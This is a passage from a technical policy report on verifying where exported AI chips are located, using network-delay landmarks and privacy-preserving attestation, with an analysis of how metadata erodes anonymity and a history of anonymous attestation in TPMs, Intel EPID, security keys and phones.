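*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing a feature that estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. The feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's announcement of its fleet-monitoring software doesn't mention delay measurements, and it states that NVIDIA's GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. Both accounts could be accurate if the delay measurement is part of this optional software. An operator could then avoid the check by not installing the software, unless a licence or a law such as the proposed US Chip Security Act required it.

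Avellar and Grunewald also report that a rudimentary delay check has worked on H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Neither source gives an error figure.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* gives error figures, but for other rented machines. Two of its three tests used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world.

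| Machine tested | Landmarks used | Radius of smallest disc | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a B200 GPU | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| With a V100 GPU | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| In Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continent only |

The B200 and V100 tests each rejected all 11 false locations. The Sofia test rejected distant cities such as Sydney and New York but accepted Reykjavik as a possible site. One landmark in the B200 test reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it.

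These results are probably better than a regulator could expect from an uncooperative operator. They assume that signals travel at fibre speed, and at vacuum speed the smallest B200 disc would grow to about 118 km. The B200 test also timed a reply from the host's network connection, so it didn't include the time a GPU would take to sign.

Accuracy depends largely on how close the nearest landmark is, so the number of landmarks matters. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for firmware. Transformer reports that this range assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Ansari's estimate is much lower, at several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. A few dozen landmarks might be enough to tell distant countries apart, but would probably leave many borders uncovered.

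Avellar and Grunewald think a delay check is possible in about a year, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years and rates the check's precision as relatively low.

### What the landmarks learn

A delay check reveals nothing about what a customer is doing with a chip, because the exchange contains no information about it, but the check may reveal the chip's site. Mulligan quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that it would reveal neither, "not even where exactly the chip is". However, the landmark's operator can see the network address that replied, the time and the delay. Few buildings hold thousands of AI chips, so a circle with a radius of 44 km might contain only one candidate. If the chip signs with its device key, the operator can also link that site to an individual chip.

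Direct anonymous attestation would hide which chip replied. Each reply would also need a pseudonym under a shared basename. Otherwise, one chip in Singapore could answer every challenge while 300 others were abroad.

The operator could hide its network address behind a relay, but the detour would add delay. Every extra millisecond would increase the radius of the disc of possible chip locations by 100 to 150 km, so the relay would have to be near the chip.

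### Three ways to disclose less

The landmark network's operator could withhold the timings and send the regulator only a country, a pseudonym and a date. This would be the easiest arrangement to build, but the chip's owner would have to trust the operator, which under the reported design would be NVIDIA.

Alternatively, each landmark could sign its timing and encrypt it for an enclave or an independent body, which would compare the timings with a map and give the regulator a signed yes or no on whether the chip is in a permitted country. If different organisations ran the landmarks, each would know only that the chip was within a certain distance of its own landmark, though it would still see the network address unless the operator used a relay.

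A device beside the chip could also judge whether the chip is in the permitted region. Ansari mentions a location check with privacy features for the tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to such an enclosure would take less than a year once the enclosure existed. With a protected clock, the enclosure could send a random number to a landmark, time the signed reply, and report to the regulator only whether the chip was in the permitted region. The operator must not be able to slow the clock, because a slow clock would make the landmark seem nearer.

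A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for an enclave or independent judge. The landmark would give its signed timing to the chip's host, and the host would prove that the timing was short enough. In the simplest version, the regulator publishes a list of landmarks with a time limit for each. At vacuum speed, a landmark 300 km from the nearest forbidden territory has a limit of 2 milliseconds, and one 45 km away has a limit of 0.3. The host then proves three things:

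1. A landmark on the list signed a timing for the regulator's current challenge.
2. The timing is within that landmark's limit.
3. A certified chip with the pseudonym K gave the reply.

The regulator learns that chip K is in the permitted region, but not which landmark timed it or how long the reply took. The proof covers a few signatures, a search of a list and one comparison, so it should take about as much computation as the proofs about attestation reports described earlier. Using the overlap of several discs would take more computation, because the host would have to prove that every forbidden place lies outside at least one of them.

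This proof hides nothing from the landmark that measured the timing. If the regulator runs the landmarks or gets data from their operators, it can still learn the site.

### Existing location proofs and their costs

Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs about locations, though not for AI chips. In *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs*, Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues divide the world into hexagons and prove that a hidden latitude and longitude lie in a particular one. The user can choose among 16 levels of detail. Each proof took less than a second to make on a rented machine with four virtual processors. In a related test, one person could prove in 0.26 seconds whether they were near another, and the recipient could check about 470 proofs per second.

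The proof does not show that the coordinates are true, so a dishonest user could enter any location. Ernstberger and colleagues suggest several remedies, including digitally signed satellite signals. They expect most of the computation for that option to go into checking the signature inside the proof, which takes about 4 million equations with the curve and software they consider. An accomplice in the permitted region could still receive the signals and forward them. Landmark timings are better protected, because forwarding a challenge adds delay. Landmarks would also be new, so their designers could choose a signature scheme that takes little computation to check inside the proof.

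Real borders are irregular, so checking them inside a proof takes a lot of computation. In *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) divided a map into squares and looked up whether each one was inside the border. Proofs take longer with small squares, but large squares cause mistakes near the boundary. Lee and colleagues reduced those mistakes by storing the distance to the boundary at each corner of a square and estimating the distance at points in between.

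The test covered a 2 km by 2 km area of Beijing with 1,052 zones and a 16-by-16 grid. The method gave completely correct answers for about 61 per cent of points, compared with about 1 per cent when each square was marked as inside or outside according to how much of it a zone covered. Checking a proof took about 1.4 times as long. A country should be easier to handle because it has one border instead of a thousand overlapping zones. A regulator could also accept only squares that lie wholly inside the permitted region. Any remaining mistakes would then be compliant chips near the border failing the check, rather than diverted chips passing it.

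Girish and colleagues go further and hide the location from the landmarks themselves. Suppose a chip could be at any of 100 points:

1. The chip commits to an encryption key.
2. The landmarks send a challenge for each of the 100 points.
3. The chip answers the challenge for its real location and sends dummy answers for the other 99. It encrypts them all and times each dummy to arrive when a real answer from that point would.
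4. The chip proves in zero knowledge that one of its encrypted answers is correct and comes from a permitted point.

The chip can send a dummy before the corresponding challenge arrives, because a dummy doesn't have to be correct. The landmarks therefore receive 100 messages at the same times wherever the chip is.

Girish and colleagues mention proving that a GPU is in a US data centre as a possible use of their scheme, but the scheme is theoretical and assumes perfectly synchronised clocks and instant computation. It protects privacy only if the landmarks follow the protocol, because a landmark that sent a challenge to just one place could detect whether the chip was there. On the internet, the chip's network address might reveal the site anyway.

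For AI chips, the delay check has reached the prototype stage. The zero-knowledge versions exist only on paper.

### Small countries, borders and larger regions

If a permitted country has only one large data centre, proving that a chip is in the country also reveals which building it is in. Cryptography cannot prevent this. The regulator could enlarge the permitted region by adding neighbouring countries, which would increase the number of sites where the chip could be.

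A data centre near a border needs a landmark close by. Suppose a site in Singapore is 12 km from Malaysia, and a fibre cable runs straight from it to a landmark d km away. The reply takes at least d/100 milliseconds. Allowing for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be anywhere in a disc of radius 1.5d around the landmark, which extends d/2 beyond the chip's true position. The nearest landmark must therefore be less than 24 km away to exclude Malaysia, and no combination of more distant landmarks can exclude it. The equipment must also be extremely fast, because a delay of 0.08 milliseconds adds 12 km to the radius. The fastest reply in the B200 test took about ten times as long as that delay.

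A regulator could put a landmark next to the data centre, but whoever ran the landmark would then know the site. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links for chips close to a border, which would require the data centre's operator to install an antenna.

Both problems become easier if the licence covers several countries. If Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia were all permitted, a Singapore landmark could accept any reply within 3.5 milliseconds, because the chip would have to be within 525 km and no fourth country is that close. The regulator would need fewer landmarks and would learn less about the site. This would suit an enforcer whose main worry is that chips will end up in China, but not one that had approved a data centre in Singapore and refused one in Malaysia.

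### When a chip moves

A delay check shows where a chip was at one moment. An operator is unlikely to gain much by moving a server abroad and back between daily checks, but a smuggler could ship a chip abroad permanently after it passes one. The regulator would notice only that a pseudonym had stopped passing checks. More frequent checks would reveal this sooner, but would also give the landmarks more information.

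Girish and colleagues' scheme could instead keep a private record of a chip's location. The chip could commit to its location every hour without revealing it, and the operator could later open only the records an investigation needed.

Delay checks also cannot track a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip cannot respond while it is in transit or in a warehouse, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. The regulator could still set a deadline for each new chip to respond from its permitted country, but a smuggled chip might be hard to recover by the time the deadline passed.

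Avellar and Grunewald describe another check that doesn't require the chip to be switched on. The regulator picks a serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. This identifies the chip but need not reveal its data centre. The extra work would be small, since a study of 1,056 GPUs found that operators already replace about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. Two days might be long enough to fly a chip back from another country, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier to make it harder to send the chip from a country where it isn't permitted.

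### When the regulator already has the address

If an export licence names a data centre's address, hiding the site from the regulator that issued the licence achieves little. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, already has the quantities and end users listed in licence applications. It also requires data centres in one of its approval programmes to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Knowing the address also makes a location check easier, because the regulator can choose suitable landmarks in advance and test only whether the chip is at that address.

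The operator may still want to hide the site from the landmark operators, the chip's manufacturer or anyone who might steal the regulator's records. An operator with five licensed sites might also want to hide how many chips each one has.

The regulator is less likely to know the address when chips pass through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a large network of small resellers around the world, and following every chip through it would be impractical. An exact location would be most useful to an enforcer in these cases, so the enforcer would probably be reluctant to accept a proof that named only a country. If the regulator has already licensed a site, a yes-or-no result from landmarks that neither it nor the manufacturer controls would probably be enough.

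## How small groups and metadata undo anonymity

A proof that a chip is in Singapore hides its site only if the chip could be at several sites there. Other disclosed facts also narrow the possibilities. A report's anonymity set is the set of chips that could have sent it, given everything the observer knows. *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026) applies this idea to Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through several relays. The paper's definition includes any auxiliary information the observer has, and a regulator would have a lot of it.

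DAA's guarantee covers only the signature, not the rest of the report, the address it came from or the time it arrived.

### Dividing 100,000 chips

Suppose 100,000 GPUs have joined an anonymous scheme, and each report discloses the chip's generation, firmware version and country. This example uses three generations, the number NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence monitors, and assumes 40 firmware versions and 30 countries.

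| What the observer knows | Average number of chips that fit |
|---|---|
| The chip has joined the scheme | 100,000 |
| Its generation (one of 3) | 33,333 |
| Its firmware version too (one of 40) | 833 |
| Its country too (one of 30) | 28 |

Each yes-or-no fact can halve the set, so 17 such facts could be enough to single out one chip among 100,000.

An average of 28 GPUs per group is fewer than the 72 in one NVIDIA NVL72 rack. The GPUs in a rack normally have the same generation, firmware and country, so they would fall into the same group. If every chip were in such a rack, about 1,390 racks would be spread over 3,600 possible groups, leaving at least 2,200 empty. Many of the other groups would contain a single rack. A GPU in one of those groups would have an anonymity set of 72, but all of them would belong to the same operator.

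Real groups would also be uneven in size, because most chips run recent firmware and a few countries have most of the chips. If one country had 60,000 chips, 70 per cent of them were Blackwells, and half of those Blackwells ran the newest firmware, the group of Blackwells on that firmware would contain 21,000 chips. In a country with 200 chips, the only Hopper GPUs on an old firmware version might be the eight in one neglected server.

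### Hiding the chip and hiding its operator

Suppose a country has 5,000 enrolled chips and one company owns them all. A report that discloses only the country hides which chip produced it but still identifies the company. If three operators instead owned 8,000, 1,500 and 500 chips, someone who always guessed the largest operator would be right 80 per cent of the time.

Many countries probably have only one or a few operators with large numbers of AI chips, and their identities are often public. Companies announce their data centres, and Epoch AI has already traced most frontier AI chips to their owners. In such countries, no signature scheme can hide which operator reported.

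A regulator that licenses operators needs to know which operator is reporting, but hiding the chip's identity still prevents the regulator from following one machine through repairs, sales and changes of customer. Operators have more reason to want anonymity from competitors, the manufacturer and foreign governments than from the regulator.

### Leaks outside the signature

The most direct leak is the network address. Public registries list the organisations that hold blocks of internet addresses, so an address often identifies the operator or its internet provider.

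Timing can link chips to one another. If 72 reports arrive within a second and describe the same firmware, they probably come from one rack. If they arrive at the same time every night, the observer can also recognise the rack after its pseudonyms change at the start of a quarter, because 72 unfamiliar pseudonyms would arrive at the usual second. NVIDIA runs its integrity checks daily or on demand, so an anonymous version might keep this regular timing unless its designers removed it.

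An issuer can also divide the chips into smaller groups by using more than one signing key. The IETF warns of this in its 2024 design for Privacy Pass, which gives web users anonymous tokens. Users whose tokens come from different issuer keys are in different anonymity sets. If a GPU maker used a new key for every production batch of 5,000 chips, 100,000 chips would fall into 20 sets, even if their reports disclosed nothing else. Shipping records might then show which operators bought chips from each batch. A dishonest maker could use a separate key for a single chip, which would let it recognize that chip's reports.

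The IETF recommends limiting the number of keys in use and checking that everyone receives the same ones. Operators could check this by comparing their keys with one another. But the maker still has to replace its key regularly to limit the damage if someone steals it.

If the issuer and regulator compare records, they can also easily identify a chip that renews its certificate at 10:00 and reports at 10:01, because the only candidates are the chips that renewed just before the report. Renewing a few days before the certificate is first needed would avoid this.

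### How repeated reports shrink the set

An observer who can link several reports can work out which chips could have sent all of them. Privacy researchers call this an intersection attack. Maintenance gaps make it easier. Suppose 3 per cent of the 100,000 chips are offline each day, independently of one another, and the observer has the operators' maintenance records. A pseudonym with no report on one day could belong to any of 3,000 chips. A second missed day leaves about 90 candidates, and a third leaves about three.

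Outages often affect a whole site. If a data centre loses power on a Tuesday and 5,000 pseudonyms fail to report that day, most of them probably belong to chips at that site. A public notice about the power cut would be enough to link those pseudonyms to the operator, without identifying any individual chip.

*Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (2013) measured how the anonymity of chat room users changes over time. A pseudonym's anonymity set was the users who had stayed online for its whole lifetime. Pseudonyms used for up to about an hour had sets of at least 250, or roughly 20 to 30 per cent of all users, but the sets shrank rapidly for longer lifetimes. GPUs in data centres go offline much less often than people leave chat rooms, so their sets would shrink more slowly, but a quarterly pseudonym lasts about 2,000 times as long as an hourly one.

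Combining separate publications can also weaken anonymity. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) studied databases in which each person shared their visible attributes with at least a set number of others. With a minimum group size of five, groups in one database averaged close to 40 people, but the effective anonymity was much lower, and combining two releases reduced it further. The same could happen if an exporting state published chip counts by firmware version and a host state published them by region.

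Relays do not fully prevent intersection attacks. *Progressive Pruning* (Döpmann, Weisenseel and Tschorsch, 2024) models an observer who sees when messages enter and leave an anonymity network but cannot read them. In the basic simulation, 2,000 senders each send a stream of messages to one of 400 receivers, and the observer knows each message's delay to within 100 milliseconds. For each sender, the observer rules out any receiver that gets too few messages or gets them at the wrong times.

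They found that long streams help to hide shorter ones but are poorly hidden themselves. The sender with the longest stream has no anonymity, because no other stream is long enough to be mistaken for theirs. For AI chips, this suggests that the operator with the largest fleet would be the hardest to hide.

### What telemetry reveals about workloads

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that detects training from a GPU's standard readings. On undisguised workloads, it identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it did almost as well with only five seconds of data. They call the readings privacy-preserving because they contain no model weights or training data. But a customer may also want to hide the fact that it is training a model, and these readings would reveal that within seconds.

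An outside probe gives similar results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, a classifier used five seconds of current measurements from an H200 to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold made little difference to accuracy.

Power and temperature readings can also reveal which kind of model is running. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, made 100 two-minute recordings of each model on an NVIDIA A40, taking readings about seven times a second. Their classifiers identified a model's family with 95 per cent accuracy among eight public language models and 91 per cent among eight vision models. Average accuracy stayed above 89 per cent when other programs ran at the same time.

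Any ordinary user of the machine can take these readings. They cover the whole chip, so when several customers share one GPU, one could spy on another. The language models were small by current standards, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and larger models spread over many GPUs might be harder or easier to recognise. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers should disable telemetry for more sensitive uses.

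A regulator's own tests can also leak information. When Monfared and colleagues sent timed puzzles to a GPU, it took longer to respond while running a small language model than while otherwise idle, and longer still while running a larger one. They also describe tiny rounding differences that distinguish GPU models, but not individual chips of the same model.

Customers of an AI service may be able to tell from its answers what type of GPU it runs on. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identified the GPU type from prompts and responses alone. Its accuracy was perfect when the model always output its most likely next word, and 76 to 80 per cent in many configurations that added randomness. An operator that hides its chips' generation in its attestations might therefore still reveal it to anyone who uses its chatbot.

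Encrypting the service's traffic doesn't hide its timing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) ran 10 language models 100 times each on the same prompt and compared the timing of the encrypted packets they sent back. It used such patterns to identify the model, the category of prompt and the task a group of AI agents was performing.

Telemetry can also undo the anonymity of the chips. The GPUs in a large training run work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Someone with anonymous readings from every chip could probably pick out the thousands of chips running one job, and so belonging to one operator. An anonymous integrity report should therefore contain no telemetry.

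### Relays and a neutral collector

A relay can forward encrypted reports without the senders' addresses, so the regulator can read a report without learning where it came from. The relay has access to the addresses but cannot decrypt the reports. This works only if the relay and the regulator don't share their records and several operators use the same relay.

*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for collecting performance data from GPUs anonymously. The GPUs send their data through Tor relays, using a new path for each message. In a test, 70 per cent of messages arrived in under 2 seconds and 90 per cent in under 8. Such delays would not matter for a daily report, but they would ruin a location check that relies on timing. The regulator would also no longer see a chip's network address, which could hint that the chip had gone abroad.

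Penrose sends the data to a neutral server, which adds up encrypted numbers it cannot read. The chip designer can decrypt only the totals. This resembles the addition of commitments described earlier, except that the designer has a key that reveals the result. McDougall and colleagues tested the system on 32 GPUs and simulated 100,000. They estimate that the server would cost about $5,500 a year, or 6 cents per GPU. Collecting the data slowed programs by 0.045 per cent on average.

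Penrose requires that the designer and the server not collude, and it assumes that GPUs send honest data. McDougall and colleagues suggest that attestation, including DAA or EPID, could show that the data came from genuine GPUs. Penrose also labels each program with a hash so the server can group data from the same program. If only one company ran a particular program, the label would link that company's GPUs.

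For integrity reports, a neutral collector could hold a day's reports, shuffle them and send them to the regulator in one batch. This would remove the arrival times as well as the addresses. The regulator would get its evidence up to a day late and would depend on the collector not to drop any reports, so operators would need signed receipts. The collector could also wait until a batch contained reports from at least five operators. A country with only one operator could never meet that minimum, so the collector would have to combine its reports with those of neighbouring countries.

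### Schedules and coarser reports

Without a collector, the regulator could set one reporting hour for every chip in the world. The hosts would send their reports in random order during that hour, so a rack's reports would no longer arrive together. The regulator would receive about 28 reports a second from 100,000 chips, which an ordinary server could probably check as they arrived. Each challenge would have to stay valid for the whole hour.

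Sending reports on a schedule does not hide how many a site sends. Small sites could add dummy messages until they sent as many as the largest one. If the largest site had 10,000 chips, each sending one 2-kilobyte message a day, every site would send about 20 megabytes a day, which is very little for a data centre. The dummies would hide the true number of reports from someone watching the network, but not from the regulator, which can tell that the dummies contain no valid signatures.

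Letting each chip report once a week instead would hide most short maintenance gaps. It would also give someone who diverted a chip up to a week before anyone could notice it was missing.

Disclosing less would enlarge the groups without adding any technical burden. If reports gave only "approved firmware" instead of one of 40 versions, and one of five regions instead of one of 30 countries, the 100,000 chips would fall into 15 groups averaging about 6,700 each. But the regulator could no longer see which chips had a newly discovered flaw, or tell a permitted country from a forbidden one in the same region. It could reduce the second problem by drawing regions that contain only permitted countries.

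### Noise in published counts

A regulator that publishes chip counts can add a random number to each one, so that it is hard to tell from the result whether a particular chip was included. Differential privacy makes this precise by requiring that adding or removing one chip changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number the publisher chooses. In the standard method, the average size of the random number is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is at most about 1.11 and the published count is off by 10 on average.

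An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 9,700, but it would make a count of 28 nearly useless. Frequent publication also weakens the protection, because readers can average 90 daily counts to cancel most of the noise. McDougall and colleagues rejected differential privacy for Penrose because the noise spoiled the detailed distributions that chip designers wanted. The noise would do less damage to a quarterly national total.

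To conceal whether a count includes an operator with 1,000 chips, the noise must be 1,000 times larger than the noise needed to conceal one chip, or 10,000 chips on average. Noise on that scale would also hide the disappearance of 300 chips.

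## How anonymous attestation has fared in phones, browsers, security keys and processors

Anonymous attestation should suit consumer devices better than AI chips, because a popular phone or laptop sells in the millions, which can make any one device hard to single out. Device makers have tried group signatures such as direct anonymous attestation (DAA), signing keys shared by large batches of devices, and intermediaries that replace a device's identity with a temporary certificate or token. Shared keys and intermediaries remain common, but group signatures have mostly gone out of use.

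### DAA in security chips

Version 1.2 of the TPM standard required support for DAA. Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that makers put these TPMs in more than 500 million computers. DAA could hide a computer's identity from whoever checked its attestation, and its designers hoped this would answer critics such as the software activist Richard Stallman, who saw the TPM as a threat to privacy.

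But owners had to switch the TPM on themselves, and the Trusted Computing Group acknowledged that this had hindered the technology. Smyth and colleagues cite a claim that only 5 per cent of the chips were switched on, which would be about 25 million, and suspect that far fewer were in active use. These figures cover every use of the TPM, so probably far fewer chips ever made a DAA signature.

Even owners who switched the TPM on had few places to send an attestation. According to *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), Intel noticed a lack of services for general-purpose TPM attestation when it was designing SGX, its enclave technology. DAA needs an issuer and a verifier, which a computer's owner can't supply.

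TPMs that attest on the web now use an older method, in which a privacy authority certifies the signing key. DAA was designed to remove that authority. *Web Authentication* (2026), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signing in to websites with a device instead of a password, lists no other type of attestation for TPMs.

### Intel's EPID

EPID had the support that DAA lacked, because Intel made the chips, certified them and later ran a free service to check their signatures. Brickell and Li gave a graphics chip as their first example of a device that might use EPID. Intel (2017) reported that it had distributed over 2.7 billion EPID keys since 2008, in its own chips and other companies' microcontrollers. That figure shows that a manufacturer can issue anonymous credentials on a very large scale, but it doesn't show how many attestations were made with them.

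In SGX, a very large deployment, EPID kept the company checking an enclave from identifying the individual processor. Developers could choose between signatures that were never linkable and signatures that were linkable when made under the same chosen name, the equivalent of DAA's basename. Intel recommended linkable signatures, which gave up some anonymity but protected better against compromise by making misuse easier to notice.

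In 2018, Intel released software that let customers run their own attestation services with ordinary ECDSA signatures. Each processor package or platform has its own certification key, according to Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*. Intel then dropped EPID from its newer Xeon Scalable server processors. It says this was mainly because data-centre customers and their suppliers had moved to ECDSA for more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Consumer processors with SGX still supported EPID in 2022, but Intel discontinued its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. By then, many products that used the service were no longer supported.

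Intel's guide to the new system gives four reasons why customers wanted to check attestations themselves. Some ran machines that could not reach the internet, some were reluctant to let a third party make decisions about trust, and some had peer-to-peer systems that worked better without a single point of verification. Others worked in environments with requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy properties. The guide doesn't specify those requirements, but a cloud company, for example, might well want to know which of its own servers had failed a check.

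The last of these is an objection to anonymity, but the others are to depending on Intel's service, which anonymous signatures do not inherently require. In principle, Intel could have given its data-centre customers the software and revocation lists to verify EPID signatures themselves.

The change also gave operators some privacy from Intel. A data centre can now download its processors' certificates in advance, store them locally and check attestations without contacting Intel each time. Intel still learns which platforms need certificates, but not when someone checks an attestation. However, the verifier can now recognise the individual platform. A company checking its own servers loses nothing by this, but an operator that had to send the same evidence to a foreign regulator would lose privacy.

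Brickell, who helped design both DAA and EPID, also worked on an alternative that uses an intermediary. *Using A Trusted Execution Environment As A Trusted Third Party* (Brickell, 2018), an Intel patent application, proposes putting the intermediary inside an enclave, much like the shared enclave described earlier.

### Security keys that share a signing key

A security key is a small device that people use to sign in to websites. It creates a separate key pair for each account, so two websites cannot link their users by comparing public keys. A website can also request an attestation of what kind of device the key is.

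Security key makers can keep attestation from identifying a person by putting the same attestation key in every device in a batch. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind these devices, recommends batches of at least 100,000. The attestation shows the website the device's model, and sometimes its firmware version, but not which device in the batch signed. This requires no intermediary, and the website only has to check an ordinary signature.

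This is the same weakness that led Camenisch to reject a single key for all TPMs, though here a leaked key compromises only one batch. ECDAA, an elliptic-curve version of DAA, would have solved this by giving each device its own secret. The web standard included it as an option, but de Water (2020), in *Remove ECDAA?*, found no support for it in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, and no device in FIDO's registry that used it. A 2018 blog post had advised developers not to implement ECDAA until its designers dealt with some security concerns, and de Water found no sign that they had. Jones (2020) added that the working group had already decided not to register an identifier for the algorithm, which made the option unusable. A month after de Water's proposal, Langley (2020), in *Remove mentions of ECDAA*, deleted it from the draft.

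FIDO kept working on the scheme for a time. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022), a later version, specifies how to sign and verify but leaves the technical details of joining out of scope, so a manufacturer would have had to design much of the issuer's side itself.

The working group's mailing list recorded the addition of "enterprise" attestation in the same week as the proposal to remove ECDAA (W3C, 2020). This option can include information that uniquely identifies a device, so that organisations can recognise the security keys they issue to their staff. The W3C standard now permits a serial number in the certificate for the most widely applicable format, but only for enterprise use, and requires the number to survive a factory reset. The same kind of device can therefore be anonymous to public websites but identifiable to the organisation that issued it.

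### Android's change from batches to renewal

Android phones also began with batch keys. Their attestation lets an app check that secure hardware on the phone holds a particular key and that the phone started approved software. Manufacturers installed each attestation key in at least 100,000 phones so that apps couldn't use it to recognise a person. But if a key leaked from a factory or a phone, Google had to choose between accepting forgeries and rejecting the many legitimate phones that shared the key.

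Google introduced a different method with Android 12 and required it for new devices from Android 13:

1. Each phone generates its own device key, and the factory sends only the public half to Google.
2. The phone later generates new attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, using the device key to prove that it is genuine.
3. Google returns certificates that expire after a short time.
4. The phone uses different attestation keys for different apps, so the apps can't link their records.

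The factory no longer handles secret keys that could leak, and Google can stop certifying one compromised phone without affecting others. Google says the part of its service that recognises the phone does not see the attestation keys, which another part certifies. But Google runs both parts, so users have to trust it to keep them separate.

This is essentially the short-lived certificate scheme described earlier for revoking AI chips, but with ordinary signatures instead of DAA. Google could change the method by updating its servers and releasing new phone software, because it controls the service and sets the requirements for phone makers.

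### Tokens that the signer cannot recognise

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, let an iPhone or Mac show a website that it is a genuine device, so the user doesn't have to solve a CAPTCHA. The tokens use the Privacy Pass protocol. Apple checks the device, a separate company such as Cloudflare or Fastly signs the token, and the website accepts it. Apple doesn't learn which website the user is visiting, and the website doesn't learn which device it is.

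The signer would normally be able to recognise a token later, but a blind signature prevents this. In the RSA version, the signer publishes numbers n and e and keeps a secret exponent d. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number back, modulo n. The signature on a token m is m^d, and the device obtains it as follows:

1. The device picks a random number r and sends m · r^e.
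2. The signer raises this to the power d, which gives m^d · r, and returns it.
3. The device divides by r, leaving m^d.

With n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, a token of 5 and r = 2, the device sends 5 · 2^3 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The signer computes 7^7, which is 28 modulo 33, and the device divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check it by computing 14^3 = 2,744, which is 5 modulo 33, the original token. The signer saw only 7 and 28, and would have seen other numbers for the same token with a different r.

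Even if the signer and the website compare all their records, they can't tell from the numbers alone which request produced which token. Collusion therefore reveals much less than it did with the old privacy authority, though timing or a special signing key could still identify a device. Someone still has to keep a service online, but a device can collect tokens before it needs them.

### Web Environment Integrity

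In 2023, some Google engineers proposed a related system, Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website ask for a signed statement that a visitor's browser was running on genuine, unmodified software. The proposal failed even though its designers intended the statement to omit anything that identified the device.

Mozilla and other browser makers opposed Google's proposal anyway. Critics feared that websites would turn away unapproved browsers and operating systems, and that a few large companies would decide which ones to approve. Google abandoned the proposal that November and turned to a narrower feature for media players inside Android apps. Sadeghi and Stüble had raised the critics' objection in 2004, about exact measurements. Hiding which device is attesting does not address it, because the objection is about who decides which software is approved.

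### Proofs over identity documents

More elaborate cryptography has since returned in phone wallets. Google announced in 2025 that its wallet would use zero-knowledge proofs to let people show they are old enough for a service, and it released Longfellow, the proof system described earlier. The website receives proof of eligibility but not the person's name, date of birth or the document's signature, which could otherwise identify the document like a serial number.

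With wallet proofs, the document's issuer can keep signing with ECDSA, and the phone needs no new secure chip because ordinary software makes the proof. DAA required much more of everyone involved, including a special signature from the chip. Wallet proofs are too new to know whether they will last, but they avoid several of DAA's obstacles. Proofs over the reports that GPUs already sign would avoid them too.

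### Why the simpler methods lasted

With either batch keys or an intermediary, the verifier checks an ordinary signature. To accept ECDAA, browser makers and websites would have needed new software and an agreed identifier, and each device maker would have needed an issuer. None of them had much reason to go first, because batch keys already prevented websites from tracking people. The main extra benefit of ECDAA was the ability to revoke a single device, which would have mattered only after someone compromised one.

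Intermediaries are also easier to fix. When researchers found flaws in TPM 2.0's commands for DAA, fixing them required changing the specification and the chips' firmware. A company that finds a flaw in its token service can often fix much of it on its own servers.

Another possible explanation is that DAA was a sound idea that failed for lack of demand and software. ECDAA and the TPM's version of DAA both fit this explanation well, since so few people or products ever used them. EPID supports it too, because anonymous attestation reached an enormous number of devices once one company provided the chips, the issuer and the service.

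The explanation fits the end of EPID less well. Intel's server customers had working software and a free service but still preferred signatures that identified the processor. Most of Intel's stated reasons concern control, so customers might have kept EPID if they could have run the service themselves. But they evidently didn't value anonymity enough to ask for that.

A regulator could fund the verification software and increase demand by requiring anonymous reports for an export licence. No consumer device maker faced such a requirement, so DAA's failure in the TPM and the failure of ECDAA are weak evidence that DAA would fail for AI chips, and stronger evidence that publishing a specification is not enough to get it adopted.

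### What is different about AI chips

A batch of 100,000 phones is a small share of the world's phones, but a batch of 100,000 frontier AI chips would be about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates exist, and more than many countries have. If a regulator revoked one leaked batch key, $3 billion worth of chips could no longer attest, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip. The regulator would probably hesitate to revoke the key, and the forger could keep using it in the meantime.

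The high value of each chip also makes an attack more likely. Brickell and Li expected revocation to be rare because extracting a key from well-protected hardware takes a physical attack. Few people would go to that trouble to imitate a security key that costs tens of dollars. An operator that had diverted 300 AI chips, worth $9 million at the same price, would have a much stronger motive.

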